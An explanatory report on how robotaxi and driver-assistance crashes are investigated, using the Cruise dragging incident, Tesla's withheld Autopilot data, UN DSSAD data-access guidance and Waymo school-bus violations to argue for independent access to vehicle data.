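The Cruise crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows what can go wrong when a company is less open. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise hired an engineering firm, which later found that the car pulled over instead of staying where it was because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

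Cruise's early public account of the crash was largely accurate about the braking, but it misled people by leaving out the dragging, which Cruise had on video. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. A review that Cruise commissioned from a law firm found that staff had tried to show regulators the full video without pointing out the dragging, and that connection problems interfered in some meetings. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its incomplete reports, and separately admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

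In a lawsuit over a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it couldn't find important data from the car's Autopilot computer. The plaintiffs' expert recovered the data from the computer and found that the car had sent Tesla a copy soon after the crash. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. In August 2025 a jury found the company partly responsible and awarded about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

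UN guidance drafted in 2026 would make DSSAD data easier to access. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the data would have to be readily available through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the company stores them in the vehicle or elsewhere. Investigators could then read the data without the company's proprietary tools. An authority that wants a replay would still have to ask separately for the full sensor data and the network.

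Investigators may also need to check an explanation against the fleet's later behavior. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo taxi drove past a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software, but the school district in Austin reported further violations afterwards. Waymo issued a recall that December, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. A company may correctly explain one violation and still miss another cause, so investigators should replay the later cases as well as the first.

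Some investigations have not yet established whether the driving system was on. Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* in October that a Tesla had hit and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a motorway in Vallejo, California. The driver said that Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, was on, and dashcam data indicated that the car had braked and swerved before impact. Police had not yet independently extracted the car's data to confirm that the system was active. The UN's DSSAD requirement doesn't cover Level 2 systems, so it wouldn't have helped them.
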